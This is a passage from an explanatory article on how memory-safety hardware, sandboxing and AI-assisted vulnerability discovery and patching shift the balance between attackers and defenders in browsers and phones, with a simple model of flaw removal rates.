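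CHERI has already stopped one flaw found by AI. A Cambridge researcher took the FreeBSD file-server overflow that Mythos Preview had exploited and triggered it on a CHERI version of the system. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that the processor stopped the overflow before it corrupted any memory. The machine still crashed, but the attacker didn't gain control. Davis works on CHERI, and a plain stack overflow is an easy case for it. The main limitation is availability, since few CHERI processors exist and existing programs gain no protection until they are recompiled for one.

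### Leaving less to reach

Even a reliable exploit achieves little if it leads to a process with few rights and little complicated code around it. The bluntest way to arrange this is to turn features off. Disabling JIT compilation, for example, blocks some exploits and lets Windows enforce its full ban on newly generated code in the renderer.

Developers can also give each task its own process. Esage lists separate sandboxes in Chrome for video decoding, printing, speech and translation, among others. An attacker who takes over the video decoder gets only the rights that decoding video requires.

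Developers can also restrict the connections between processes. Chrome's developers can specify which kinds of process may use an interface, and a tool enforces this when they build the browser. The receiving process checks the format of each message and can shut down a sender whose message is malformed. Esage records bypasses of both measures, for instance where developers made an interface available too widely.

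New features can undo this work. Google's Project Zero published a chain against the Pixel 10 that needed no action from the victim. VPNCentral's article on it, *Google Project Zero details zero-click exploit chain for Pixel 10 devices*, pointed out that phones now read incoming media in the background to transcribe audio, index files and prepare previews. Each of these features exposes another parser to strangers' files, as support for looping animations did in FORCEDENTRY. Google fixed the Pixel flaws by February 2026.

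A less obvious problem is a component that appears on both sides of a boundary. If a renderer and the browser process use the same image decoder, one flaw in it may supply two links in the chain, so the attacker has to find only one flaw where the designers expected two. Chrome uses the same memory allocator in both processes, so a technique for corrupting the allocator's records could help in each. Sharing also means that one improvement to the allocator protects both processes.

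### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether machines could both attack and repair software. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?* reports that 42 teams took part. In the final in August 2025, seven systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted, and wrote patches without human help. DARPA announced that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize. The contest scored individual flaws and patches, so it didn't test whether the systems could identify which flaws formed a chain.

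Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. The model had already found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of its findings, according to Carlini and colleagues. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the model helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone, compared with 22 in an earlier test of Claude Opus.

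By version 156, Google had fixed 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported, and these fixes had the clearest effect on chains. TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali* reports that Google's release notes credit several of the flaws to Anthropic's researchers "assisted by Claude". Thirteen of the 62 were sandbox escapes, and fixing those alone broke every chain that paired one of them with a renderer flaw. An attacker could rebuild some of these chains only by finding another escape.

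Maintainers have to check each report before they can fix the bug it describes. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose more than tenfold, from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, and most are now correct. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic held back reports of several hundred possible kernel crashes because he hadn't had time to confirm them.

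AI can do some of this work too. Anthropic's researchers checked a patch written by Claude and sent it with one of the company's Firefox reports. People still have to review such patches carefully, because a fix can create a new flaw, as one did in the TUN driver.

Disclosure can also help attackers. Kumari reports that Hacktron's AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let a stranger run commands, and that attackers began using it after the details became public. Finding a flaw protects users only if the fix reaches them before an exploit does.

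### Who gains

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the end, though they accept that the transition may be rough. Fuzzers also worried people when they were new, but they are now a standard way to find flaws before attackers do. Developers could eventually have models search all new code before releasing it. The CHERI Alliance's *AI has compressed the attack timeline* argues that attackers are already pulling further ahead. The alliance exists to promote CHERI, and Anthropic sells models to defenders, so each has an interest in its conclusion.

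Removing flaws faster can make long chains rare even if new code keeps adding flaws. Suppose, as a simple model, that new code adds *a* flaws a month and defenders remove a fraction *r* of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at *a* / *r*. With 10 new flaws a month and 10% removed, it settles at 100. If AI doubles the rate of removal, it settles at 50, and the expected number of four-flaw chains falls to a sixteenth. Some optimists expect defenders to use up the supply of flaws, but in this model that can't happen while new code keeps adding them.

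The evidence is mixed on how close any program is to that point. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which suggests that intensive checking can nearly exhaust what a given model can find in a fairly small program. In Firefox, the newer model found 12 times as many flaws as the older one had, which suggests that a later model may find flaws in a browser that an earlier one missed, though the two searches may have differed in effort.

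Under the model, the answer also differs between devices. A phone that no longer gets updates has a removal rate of zero, so every flaw that researchers publish for newer phones may still work on it. Older iPhones also lack the hardware for tagging. Discord's old copy of Chrome had a milder form of the update problem, and the patch gap puts even people who update promptly at risk.

Defenders therefore seem likely to gain most in browsers and phones that update automatically, where attackers need several flaws at once. Attackers have better prospects against neglected equipment, especially where a single flaw is enough. The balance depends largely on how long only defenders have the best models. Anthropic allows up to 135 days (about four and a half months) between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, only slightly longer than the four-month lead over freely downloadable models that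 Hacktron's tester estimated.
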